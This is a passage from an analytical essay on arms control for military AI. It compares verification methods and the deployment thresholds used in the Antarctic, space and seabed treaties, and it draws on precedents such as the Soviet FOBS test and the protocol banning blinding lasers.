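This conclusion goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or weapon platforms. They left out components (such as microprocessors), technologies that improve other weapons (such as electricity), and support functions (such as communications). This was reasonable, because most of the excluded technologies would have fallen into the dead zone and seemed to confirm the theory, when in fact states had little to gain from limiting them. But Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology too, so their own rule would have excluded it.

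Their results for cyber weapons and for drones since 2006 are the closest evidence they have, and both support their pessimism. But neither closely matches every military use of AI. A warship's missile-defence system, for example, uses software but also needs radars and launchers, which other states can see. The theory is more informative about such a system than about AI in general.

### Four ways to check on military AI

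Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful. They describe four ways states could respond to the problem: intrusive inspections, limits on physical features, rules on observable behaviour, and controls on computing hardware. Each has a serious weakness.

Intrusive inspections would let outsiders examine the code, but could show a rival where a weapon is vulnerable. In future, inspectors might be able to test software without seeing its private details. A report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests examining only part of the system. Inspectors would choose "verification zones," such as the subsystem that fires a weapon, and confirm that no AI could control them. They could also look for AI chips and trace which subsystems those chips control. This would keep the rest of the machine hidden, but it would miss software that only recommends a target to a person who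 nearly always agrees.

Inspectors would still have to prevent later changes. CSET suggests recording a cryptographic hash of the approved code, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It also suggests attaching a monitor that picks up the radiation a computer gives off as it runs, since an unusual pattern could be a sign of tampering. CSET says both ideas need more research. Lamberth and Scharre warn that if an army updated its software for ordinary reasons just before a conflict, an alert from continuous monitoring might convince its rivals that it was breaking the treaty. States could instead build the approved code into hardware that nobody can rewrite, but then an army could not correct a fault without replacing the part.

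Some of the necessary technology already exists in a weaker form. Cloud companies use chips that can give cryptographic evidence of what they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between these commercial systems and ones that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips.

Better tools may not make inspections safer, though. Coe and Vaynman expect improved sensors to help arms control, because states that can see more from a distance need inspectors less. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that AI could instead make arms control harder. The same analysis that detects a violation can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, and a rival might store those records and learn more from them later with better systems. The inspected state therefore hands over less, which leaves its rival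 with more doubts and a reason to ask for more. Daley proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

Limits on physical features, such as a ban on all small armed drones, can be checked without examining code, but they also forbid much else. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when governments could not tell which civilian vehicles and factories might soon serve an army. Governments could in theory have banned all mechanised vehicles, both civilian and military, which would have made violations easy to spot but come at a large cost to the economy. A ban on a whole class of hardware is more realistic when civilians have little use for that hardware.

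Rules on behaviour apply to what a system does, whatever its code. For instance, states could agree on how uncrewed warships must act near other vessels, or on how an armed one should signal that it is about to use force. Any crew nearby could see whether the ship followed the rule. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend regulating behaviour when a technology is in the dead zone, but they point out that other states can respond only after the damage is done. A state could also change the ship's behaviour quickly with an update, and some uses of AI have no behaviour that outsiders can see. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of AI in nuclear command and control.

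Controls on computing hardware rely on chips being physical objects and on only a few companies being able to make the most advanced ones. Much recent research on verification focuses on hardware because the largest AI models are trained in big data centres that use a lot of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing, from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that the technical methods need much more research before states can rely on them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that hidden facilities are the weak point in verification, since small ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

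For most weapons, a violation is harder to detect after the model has been trained. Lamberth and Scharre note that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and that models are easy to copy. Developers released an open equivalent of GPT-3, an early language model, about 14 months after the original. Other states could not tell from a count of chips in data centres whether an army had put a copy of such a model into a weapon.

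An advisory program in a military headquarters is the hardest to detect. It has no distinctive size or shape, it may need few chips, and foreign governments cannot watch it work. Inspections are the only remaining way to find it, but almost everything in the building is secret.

### What if one side intends to cheat?

Some opponents of AI arms control think no method of checking would be enough. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They claim that China favors one because it intends to cheat. In their view, the United States would obey the rules because its courts and institutions enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips,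 so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They want the United States and its allies to deny China the technology instead.

Their evidence about China's intentions comes mainly from its record on trade agreements, though they also cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. These examples may be a reason for distrust, but they do not show what China would do under an AI treaty. An intention to cheat would not by itself rule out a treaty either, because verification is meant to deal with states that might cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring removes the need for trust, since a state that expects to be caught has no reason to cheat. Researchers on AI verification also plan for determined cheats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions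 of dollars on defeating the checks.

The German example supports this reply better than Dodge and Hochberg's argument, because by their own account other countries knew about the violations but lacked the political will to respond. Coe and Vaynman add that British and French officials thought the Allied inspections in Germany worked, and that the British grew worried as the inspections ended in the 1920s. The Allies' main failure was that they didn't enforce the treaty, and inspectors could not have enforced it for them.

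Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger case that AI cannot be inspected. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and that an inspector would find nothing different about it. This is a strong objection to any treaty that allows states to keep general-purpose models but forbids certain private uses, but a much weaker objection to rules for weapons that other states can see or measure.

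Their own policy also depends on knowing where the technology goes. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought access to such chips through cloud services. A government trying to keep chips from a rival has to track many of the same things as one trying to verify a treaty, but without the rival's help.

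The point about who is ahead is harder to answer. Daley accepts that if a lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state has little reason to let others monitor it. He thinks an agreement is more plausible if neither side can be sure its lead will last. Hostility alone has not prevented agreements in the past, and according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

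Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley gives the example of the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections were necessary. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much risk to accept, rather than scientific ones. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that would have required inspectors.

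## Who is already present, and what would they give up?

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which the two sides could not agree how to check. The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed also had exemptions, mostly for what governments were already doing there. Governments therefore gave up little by signing. Similar exemptions for AI would leave much less to ban, because more than a billion people and some armed forces already use it.

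### Antarctica: twelve countries and seven claims

According to Antarctica NZ's *Signing of the Antarctic Treaty*, the twelve countries that signed the treaty were those whose scientists had worked in and around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort in 1957–58. Seven of them (Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom) claimed parts of the continent, and the Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims and recognised none, but each said it had grounds to make one.

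Antarctica had little military or economic value to give up. In *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, Boggs (1957) circulated a draft US policy that described the continent as having "little or no present economic value" and only remote strategic significance. The draft still recommended that the United States announce a claim by January 1959 and keep the continent under the control of friendly powers. But Soviet scientists had already built stations in territory that Australia claimed, and an American claim might not make them leave. When the twelve governments met in Washington in 1959, three of the four active Soviet bases were in that territory, according to Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*.

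The treaty avoided the dispute by freezing the claims. Under Article IV, a country does not give up its own claim or accept anyone else's by signing. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Building another station therefore gives a government no legal advantage over its rivals.

Armed forces could still support research, and the twelve original signatories kept a privileged position in running the Antarctic Treaty. The text published by the United Nations allows a country that joins later to take part in the regular decision-making meetings only while it does substantial research in Antarctica.

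### Space: two powers and their satellites

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were the only major space powers, and the United States, at least, had no plans for the weapons that the Outer Space Treaty banned from orbit. According to a document from the NRO, the US agency that runs spy satellites, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric thought nothing would encourage a Soviet programme to build such weapons more than an American one.

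Both countries used orbit for other military purposes. A US policy paper from the 1960s, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, said that satellites for communications, observation and navigation were already being developed and used, and recommended continuing with them. The treaty did not restrict these satellites. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, points out that the treaty also did not cover nuclear missiles that pass through space or most anti-satellite weapons.

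Article IV doesn't mention spying from orbit, which the two powers had disagreed about. The United States considered it defensive and compared it to observation from the high seas, while the Soviet Union called it espionage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*.

A ban that allowed spy satellites could still have interfered with them if it required inspections. In April 1962 the United States proposed a disarmament plan that included a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit. To verify it, states would have inspected space vehicles and given advance notice of every launch. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* warned that this would affect the American reconnaissance programme. The 1967 treaty neither banned spy satellites nor required inspections in orbit.

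### The seabed: submarines and listening devices

The seabed was busier. In April 1969 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wrote that the United States had more military and commercial installations there than any other nation. They believed that the Soviet Union had "little or nothing" there to inspect. Ware (1969) forwarded their paper to the Secretary of Defense in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*.

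The Joint Chiefs opposed a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed. They had no plan to put any there, but they thought the United States might need to one day. They also thought the Soviet Union would give up less, because it had more room to deploy missiles on land and less access to the deep oceans.

The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have banned all military use of the seabed. According to FAS, this included the surveillance systems that the United States had fixed to the ocean floor to track submarines and regarded as essential to its defence. The American draft banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) told diplomats that the ban would not affect "surveillance or deployment of missile submarines." It also argued for acting early, since agreement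 might be impossible once states had started to deploy weapons there.

The Soviet Union accepted the narrower aim in August (Smith, 1969, *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*). When the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft in October, the American delegate explained that a submarine would not break the treaty even while anchored to the seabed or resting on it.

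The United States also protected its listening devices from inspectors. The Soviet draft would have opened all seabed installations to inspection if each side could inspect the other's. The Defense Department had long wanted an inspection clause in every arms control agreement, but it opposed this one. It doubted that inspections so deep underwater could work, and the Joint Chiefs feared pressure to reveal where all the American devices were and what they did. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* pointed out the awkward possibility that the United States would ask for less inspection than the Soviet Union would accept. The final treaty lets states check on each other only if doing so does not interfere with lawful activities.

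The United States mainly gave up the option of putting nuclear weapons on the seabed. The Joint Chiefs thought that option was valuable, and they may have been right to worry about a future they could not predict. But no American force depended on nuclear weapons there, and the government signed the treaty despite the Chiefs' objections.

### How widely AI is already used

AI has far more users than any of these places had, and most of those users are civilians. They would not sign a treaty, but a general ban on AI would affect them all.

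Far fewer companies make the most capable models. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest ones available to the public. The best models with downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, come from China and are somewhat less capable than the best closed models.

The leading AI developers are concentrated in two countries, much as space programmes were in the 1960s. But anyone with suitable hardware can download, copy and adapt an open model. The United States and China could agree to restrict the next generation of models, but they could not easily recall those already downloaded.

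AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that a state cannot build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China despite export controls, and more efficient algorithms can partly make up for a shortage. The commentary also argues that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. This makes it harder to find a natural threshold below which states have gained little.

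A ban that covered civilian uses would also force companies to replace software they already rely on, a problem that hardly arose with the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed.

### Military AI in service

Armed forces already use AI too. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare 2026) reports that American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System software to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. Some militaries also use AI to recommend courses of action to commanders. Remotely piloted drones, some with autonomous functions, are common in current wars.

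Maven's best-known use in Iran is also the most disputed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the strikes, a Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, and destroyed it. According to the authorities in Iran, the strike killed 168 people, including over 110 children. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite an investigation by the American news outlet Military Times that gave a targeting failure as the likely cause. According to the investigation, Maven had processed old data that still listed the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for more than a decade.

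The press reported this as a likely cause, but it has not been established. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because old data can also mislead officers who plan a strike without AI. Tefera and colleagues believe the speed of the operation led people to defer to the system. This is plausible, but showing it would require evidence of who checked the target and what they saw.

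In June 2026 governments discussed military AI in Geneva, at the first meeting on the subject under UN auspices. They considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare reports that they did not agree on any. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend. A binding ban on AI in targeting would require the United States to give up a system it had used in a war two months before the meeting.

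### The cost of giving up AI

The economic argument against restricting AI is that a country would lose growth as well as weapons. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, presents it as a game in which each company or state either slows its AI development or speeds it up. Speeding up is the better choice for each of them, because it gains a lead if its rivals slow down and avoids falling behind if they speed up. Yet everyone might be safer if all slowed down.

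Dasdan then compares AI with nuclear weapons, and with chemical and biological weapons, on eight dimensions:

- strategic value
- how far civilian and military uses can be separated
- ease of verification
- damage to a state's reputation from having the technology
- barriers to entry
- availability of substitutes
- time available to negotiate
- whether economic and military motives point the same way

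AI comes out worst on all eight dimensions, but the dimensions overlap, which makes the result less decisive. AI's usefulness to both economies and armies largely explains its bad scores on strategic value, separability and motives. The ratings are also Dasdan's own judgements, in terms such as "extreme" and "low," in a preliminary working paper.

The contrast in cost between AI and closed places would be at least as large, though Dasdan does not make this comparison. No country's economy depended on a military base in Antarctica or a warhead in orbit. It is less certain how much a country would lose today by giving up AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity only modestly, but Dasdan argues that even a small advantage in growth compounds over time.

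Dasdan's argument depends heavily on his claim that AI research and development is "completely inseparable" between civilian and military uses. He is largely right about research, chips and general-purpose models, and Hickey's work on foundation models supports this. But Dasdan also concludes that stopping military AI would require stopping economic AI. This does not follow, because he describes the two as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", and a treaty can restrict a context, as a ban by function would.

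Dasdan also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. No treaty limited those drones, and the two countries were already fighting, so the example is weak evidence about a ban that states agree on in peacetime.

The pessimists have better support from history. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, finds that states have rarely controlled information technologies, partly because leaders feared giving up a national advantage. For example, no international agreement has restricted process automation, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War. But Dumbacher groups autonomous weapons separately, with physical technologies such as aviation, spaceflight and nuclear fission. States have made binding agreements on several of these, though for autonomy she lists only a political declaration. Her evidence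 is therefore a stronger argument against controlling AI in general than against banning a particular weapon that uses it.

### What a narrow ban would cost

In Dasdan's game, a state that restrains itself gives up the benefits of AI as a whole. Supporters of a narrow ban can reply that a state accepting one would give up only the advantage of the banned military use and would keep civilian AI, including chatbots and the AI used in factories and medical research. AI Frontiers similarly recommends separate rules for each sector, often through existing institutions, and stresses that AI is not itself a weapon.

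The reply is strongest when a ban is easy to check without examining civilian systems, since inspections could expose the trade secrets of companies whose products the ban did not cover. The United States had a similar worry about its lawful devices on the seabed, so it refused inspections. States could also refuse inspections for AI, but they would then have to rely on what they could see from outside.

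Even a narrow ban can take away capabilities that armed forces rely on. Tefera and colleagues want states to act before autonomous systems become so embedded in military doctrine that any state would lose too much by limiting them. Software that helps find targets, such as Maven, is already partly embedded. Governments that use it would probably demand an exemption, as the United States did for its listening devices, and a treaty with that exemption would leave Maven in service.

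## When does a banned system count as deployed?

An exemption for weapons already in service works only if the parties agree on when a weapon enters service. The treaties on space, the seabed and Antarctica identify this point with verbs such as "install" and "establish," which describe physical acts in a particular place. Deploying military AI may involve no such act, because the last step before a banned use can be a change of settings.

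### What the treaties' verbs forbid

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to "place in orbit" any object carrying a nuclear weapon, to "install" such weapons on celestial bodies, or to "station" them in space in any other way. All three acts happen after launch, so a state can design an orbital bomb, build it and store it next to a launch pad without breaking the treaty.

The Seabed Treaty's ban applies slightly earlier. States may not "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, or any launchers or other structures specifically designed for them. An empty nuclear launcher on the seabed is therefore a violation, whereas an empty satellite designed to carry a warhead is legal in orbit. States may still develop either one on land.

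The Antarctic Treaty forbids activities as well as objects. It bans establishing military bases and testing any type of weapon, so a test violates the treaty even if the army removes the weapon the next day.

A ban on a single physical act is easiest to enforce when the act is slow and conspicuous. In 1969 the American delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva argued that nuclear weapons on the seabed would be hard to hide, because deploying a militarily useful number would require sophisticated equipment, unusual engineering and a very visible support effort. India's delegate was less confident, and asked how anyone would know what was down there if a nuclear power could refuse to disclose its activities or let others into its installations.

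### Submarines and crawling vehicles

The seabed negotiators also had to decide when a moving vehicle counted as "emplaced." According to Dore's *International Law and the Preservation of the Ocean Space and Outer Space* (1982), the original American draft banned only "fixed" nuclear weapons and launching platforms. The joint draft with the Soviet Union replaced "fixed" with "emplant or emplace." Submarines resting on the bottom remained exempt because the United States regarded them like any other ship.

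The British delegate, Lord Chalfont, then asked about "creepy-crawlies," vehicles that would carry nuclear weapons along the ocean floor and could navigate only while touching it. A ban on "fixed" weapons might not have covered them. The American exemption was for vehicles that can navigate in the water above the seabed. Crawlers cannot, so by that reasoning the ban covers them. Because the exemption depends on what a vehicle can do rather than what it is doing at the time, the same missile could be legal in a submarine lying on the seabed and illegal in a crawler next to it.

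### The Soviet weapon that did not complete an orbit

In November 1967, a month after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had tested a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). The weapon, a modified R-36 missile, put its payload on an orbital path over the southern hemisphere, and a retrorocket brought the payload down before it completed an orbit. In a war, the missile could carry a warhead of two to three megatons and evade American early-warning radar by flying lower and approaching from the south.

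According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, McNamara said the tests did not violate the treaty because the test vehicle carried no warhead, it came down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not prohibit developing weapons. Another article in The Space Review reports that he had consulted Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, about the treaty's original intent.

The lack of a warhead was enough to make the tests legal, because Article IV covers only objects that carry weapons of mass destruction. The argument about a full orbit was weaker. State Department officials, whom McNamara had not warned about his announcement, argued internally that nothing in the treaty limited its ban to full orbits, but the administration overruled them. The department later argued that even a test with a nuclear warhead would have been legal, because a "true" orbital bombardment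 system would keep its weapons in orbit more permanently.

A few months earlier, the State Department had concluded internally that an American missile-defence system with nuclear weapons in orbit would violate the treaty. Together, the two positions meant that a state could not base nuclear weapons in space but could launch them from the ground and send them briefly through orbit. The Space Review attributes this interpretation less to the treaty's wording than to the administration's need for Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

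The 1979 SALT II treaty would have applied much earlier in a weapon's life, since its text prohibits developing and testing fractional orbital missiles as well as deploying them, but it never entered into force. In 2018 President Putin showed a video of a new missile, the RS-28 Sarmat, attacking by a similar southern route. The State Department accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with its new weapons but did not allege a violation of the Outer Space Treaty. According to The Space Review, the 1967 precedent may be part of the reason it did not.

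The phrase "place in orbit" proved ambiguous when the Soviet Union tested a system that completed less than one full orbit. The United States then decided whether such a system had been placed in orbit based partly on what else it wanted from the Soviets.

### The alleged Russian nuclear satellite

Since 2024 the United States has alleged that Russia is developing a satellite that would use a nuclear explosion to disable other satellites. In April 2026 the head of US Space Command said Russia was "thinking about placing in orbit" such a weapon (*Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns*, Washington Examiner, 2026). The US Defense Intelligence Agency described the programme again in a report that November (David, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, Space.com, 2026).

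Under Article IV, Russia can legally develop and store the weapon. Putting it in orbit would violate the treaty even if Russia never detonated it, as Cotterell (2026) points out in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* A detonation would also violate the 1963 test ban.

The allegation became more urgent on 23 November 2026, when three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected a launch by the end of the year. Lewis (2026) summarises their claims in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*. The satellite, Sputnik-S, had reportedly been fully built and in the Moscow area for several years. In early November, there were warnings that Russia could launch it within 60 days and that it would be operational soon afterwards. If the reports are true, Russia has had a finished orbital weapon for years without violating Article IV.

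The German reports may not be true. Lewis notes that they variously say Russia "could" launch the satellite, intends to, or "apparently plans" to, and that they omit how confident the intelligence analysts were. Russia's embassy in Berlin rejected the reports as propaganda. *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026) reports that Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Newsweek he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit. As of 30 November, no country was known to have placed a nuclear weapon in orbit.

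A related satellite, Cosmos 2553, has been in orbit since February 2022. US officials say it tests technology for the weapon, but it is not considered a weapon itself, according to The Jerusalem Post. Russia says it tests electronics. An American official responded that radiation in its orbit, about 2,100 kilometres up, is too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described. Some outside experts think the satellite is mainly for remote sensing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) says Sputnik-S is believed to be an operational variant of Cosmos 2553. If so, the two satellites may be closely related in design, and Sputnik-S would be illegal because of its warhead.

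The United States and Japan tried to extend the ban to development. Samson, Walton and Brett (2025) explain in *FAQ*, a briefing for the Secure World Foundation, that the two countries' draft Security Council resolution of April 2024 called on states "not to develop" nuclear weapons specifically designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. In December the General Assembly voted 167 to 4 for a resolution that also urged states not to develop such weapons, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding.

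American officials were fairly relaxed about the placement rule in the 1960s. They were very confident they could detect a launch, though they admitted that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify once in orbit. They reasoned that one bomb in space would not upset the strategic balance and that a useful system would need many. This reasoning does not apply to a weapon meant to destroy satellites, since just one could threaten thousands of them. Such a weapon would also stay over other countries from the day it was launched, giving them less warning of an attack, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026).

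Even so, Russia could not put Sputnik-S in orbit without a rocket launch, which other states would see. Military AI can become operational without any comparable event.

### From research to use

A military AI system typically goes through eight stages, and outsiders can observe something different at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Engineers develop methods, many of them also useful to civilians | Papers, patents, hiring and budgets |
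| Training | Developers train a model or fine-tune an existing one | A large data centre for the biggest models, perhaps nothing for a small one |
| Integration | Engineers connect the model to sensors, radios and weapons | New cameras or antennas, but not the code |
| Testing | The army tries out the system | Flights and explosions on a test range, but not whether a person approved the target |
| Delivery to units | Soldiers receive the system | Vehicles, depots, contracts and exercises |
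| Authorization | A commander or minister permits a particular mode of operation | Usually nothing, unless the order leaks |
| Activation | An operator switches the mode on | Perhaps a change in radio traffic |
| Use | The system attacks, or advises someone who does | Damage and wreckage, but rarely who or what chose the target |

Delivery is the easiest stage to observe for a system with its own hardware, but outsiders see only the hardware. A program that advises a headquarters can be delivered over a network, so outsiders may not notice even its delivery.

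The stages also repeat. A warhead goes into orbit once, but an army may retrain a model and send out a new version every few weeks. A system that complied with a treaty at delivery may stop complying after one update and comply again after the next.

### A drone with a removable approval step

Suppose an army receives 5,000 small attack drones. Each drone looks for targets with its camera, sends a picture to an operator, and attacks only if the operator approves. One software setting removes the approval step, and the drone then attacks whatever its software selects. A treaty bans the deployment of weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. Four events could count as the moment of deployment.

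**Delivery.** If the ban covers any weapon that *can* attack without approval, the army breaks the ban when it receives the drones, even if nobody changes the setting. The rule for submarines and crawlers similarly depends on what a vehicle can do. The army could still develop and test the drones and keep all 5,000 in a factory warehouse, much as Russia has allegedly kept Sputnik-S near Moscow.

It is hard to decide what "can" includes. If it includes only what the drone's software can do at delivery, the manufacturer can leave the setting out and add it later. But if it includes anything the drone could do after an update, the ban might cover almost every armed drone with a camera and a good enough processor.

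A ban could instead apply when an army installs a software update that lets its drones attack without approval. Drones without the update would be exempt, but the army could finish and test it, then keep it on a server until a war began. According to the German reports, Russia would need up to 60 days to launch one satellite, whereas an army with a working network might update thousands of drones in a few hours. If the drones' original software already had a setting that allowed such attacks, there would be no update for the ban to cover.

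A ban that covered only the order to use the mode would let armies field drones that have it, train crews to use it and write war plans that depend on it. The order would probably be secret, though a named person would give it, and a court or inquiry could later hold that person responsible. But such a ban would do little to reassure a rival in peacetime. The American interpretation of FOBS had a similar weakness, since it let the Soviet Union keep the missiles ready on the ground.

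**The first attack.** A ban on use alone would permit everything until a drone attacked without an operator's approval. The attack might be public, but the wreckage may not show whether an operator approved the target. The best evidence would be in the control station's records, which belong to the attacker. Other states would also learn of the deployment only after the attack, too late for the ban to be preemptive in practice.

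An earlier threshold bans more weapons that their owners may never misuse, while a later one gives other states less warning. Delivery seems the best threshold for this drone, because the other events may leave no visible sign before an attack. This threshold would work better if the treaty also required a physical lock that kept the drone from attacking without the operator's signal. The army would then have to modify each drone by hand to remove the approval step, which would take time and might attract attention.

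The objection to a lock is military, because an enemy can jam the radio link between the drone and its operator and make a drone that must wait for a signal useless. Jamming is one of the main reasons an army would want the setting, so states that expect heavy jamming would have a strong reason to refuse the lock.

Any of these rules would also produce borderline cases like FOBS. An operator might approve a whole column of vehicles instead of a single truck, or the drone might lose its link after approval and choose another target nearby. A state that wanted to keep such a weapon could say that a few seconds of autonomy didn't count, just as the United States said that FOBS didn't count because it completed only part of an orbit. The first governments to face such a case might settle it for reasons that have little to do with drones.

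### How existing rules handle the drone

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, applies at more than one stage. The January 2023 version defines autonomous weapons by capability and requires senior officials to review most of them before formal development and again before fielding. A later version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets are substantially different.

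Officials could still class the 5,000 drones as either semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether they gave more weight to the drones' intended use or their capability. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and it generally exempts such weapons from the senior review. The drones fit this description with the approval step on, but they can attack without approval once someone changes the setting. The directive is also an internal policy rather than a promise to other states, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

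The May 2025 draft text on autonomous weapons under the CCW also relied on capability, describing a weapon that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. This seems to cover the drones at delivery if their software already includes the setting. It does not settle whether a drone that needs an update first is covered, so two governments could accept the same text and still disagree about whether the army had deployed a banned weapon.

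## Have states banned technologies in advance without closing a place?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments are discussing autonomous weapons, already contains a preemptive ban on a technology. In October 1995 its parties adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one in war. The ban applies everywhere, and it has held. Most earlier attempts to restrict new weapons were less successful, largely because governments had to guess how the weapons would develop.

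### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, reports that several countries were also developing laser weapons, and that the American and Chinese programmes included some meant to injure eyesight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four meetings of experts on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. It warned the 1995 conference that large-scale production and export were about to begin, and it expected a blinding laser to cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The weapon was close to deployment, but no army relied on it yet.

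Protocol IV prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they also have other functions in combat. It also bars states from transferring such weapons to anyone, but not from developing or building them.

Governments took care to keep their other lasers legal. The United States would accept the protocol only if it did not restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding or countering optical devices. Sweden, which had proposed a ban, said that no modern armed force, including its own, would accept limits on laser technology in general. The final text exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of a lawful use. It also allows dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily. American troops in Iraq used dazzlers in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints.

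An army may also legally use a laser to burn a soldier to death, but may not use one designed to blind him. In Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, called this an anomaly.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, reported that no party had violated the protocol and that no state had used a blinding laser in armed conflict. She argues that this is because states gave up very little. They understood the lasers well enough to know what they were renouncing, and a dazzler could often achieve the same military aim.

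Human Rights Watch puts more weight on the low price of blinding lasers. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would have the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, after which their own soldiers would face them. Human Rights Watch thinks this helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. This is compatible with Crootof's explanation, which concerns what states lost by accepting the ban rather than what they gained.

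Technical difficulty probably does not explain the restraint, because CNAS points out that many armed forces could build such a laser. But CNAS also suspects that if lasers with other purposes accidentally blinded many soldiers in a future war, armies would soon start blinding soldiers deliberately. States could use the exemption for accidental blinding, which made the protocol acceptable, to evade the ban. Doctors would notice an unusual number of blinded soldiers, but they could not tell from the injuries whether the laser was designed to blind.

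Human Rights Watch offered the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof objected that blinding lasers have a good legal substitute, whereas autonomous weapons are uniquely effective, particularly where a human could not survive or react fast enough.

### Gas, submarines and aircraft

Governments at the Hague conference of 1899 banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. No army had yet used them in war. China's delegate overlooked this ban when he or she said, after states adopted Protocol IV, that they had banned an inhumane weapon before its first use "for the first time in human history."

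The failure of the gas ban is usually blamed on a loophole in the Hague declaration. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released about 170 tons of chlorine from canisters instead of projectiles. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration did not cover canisters.

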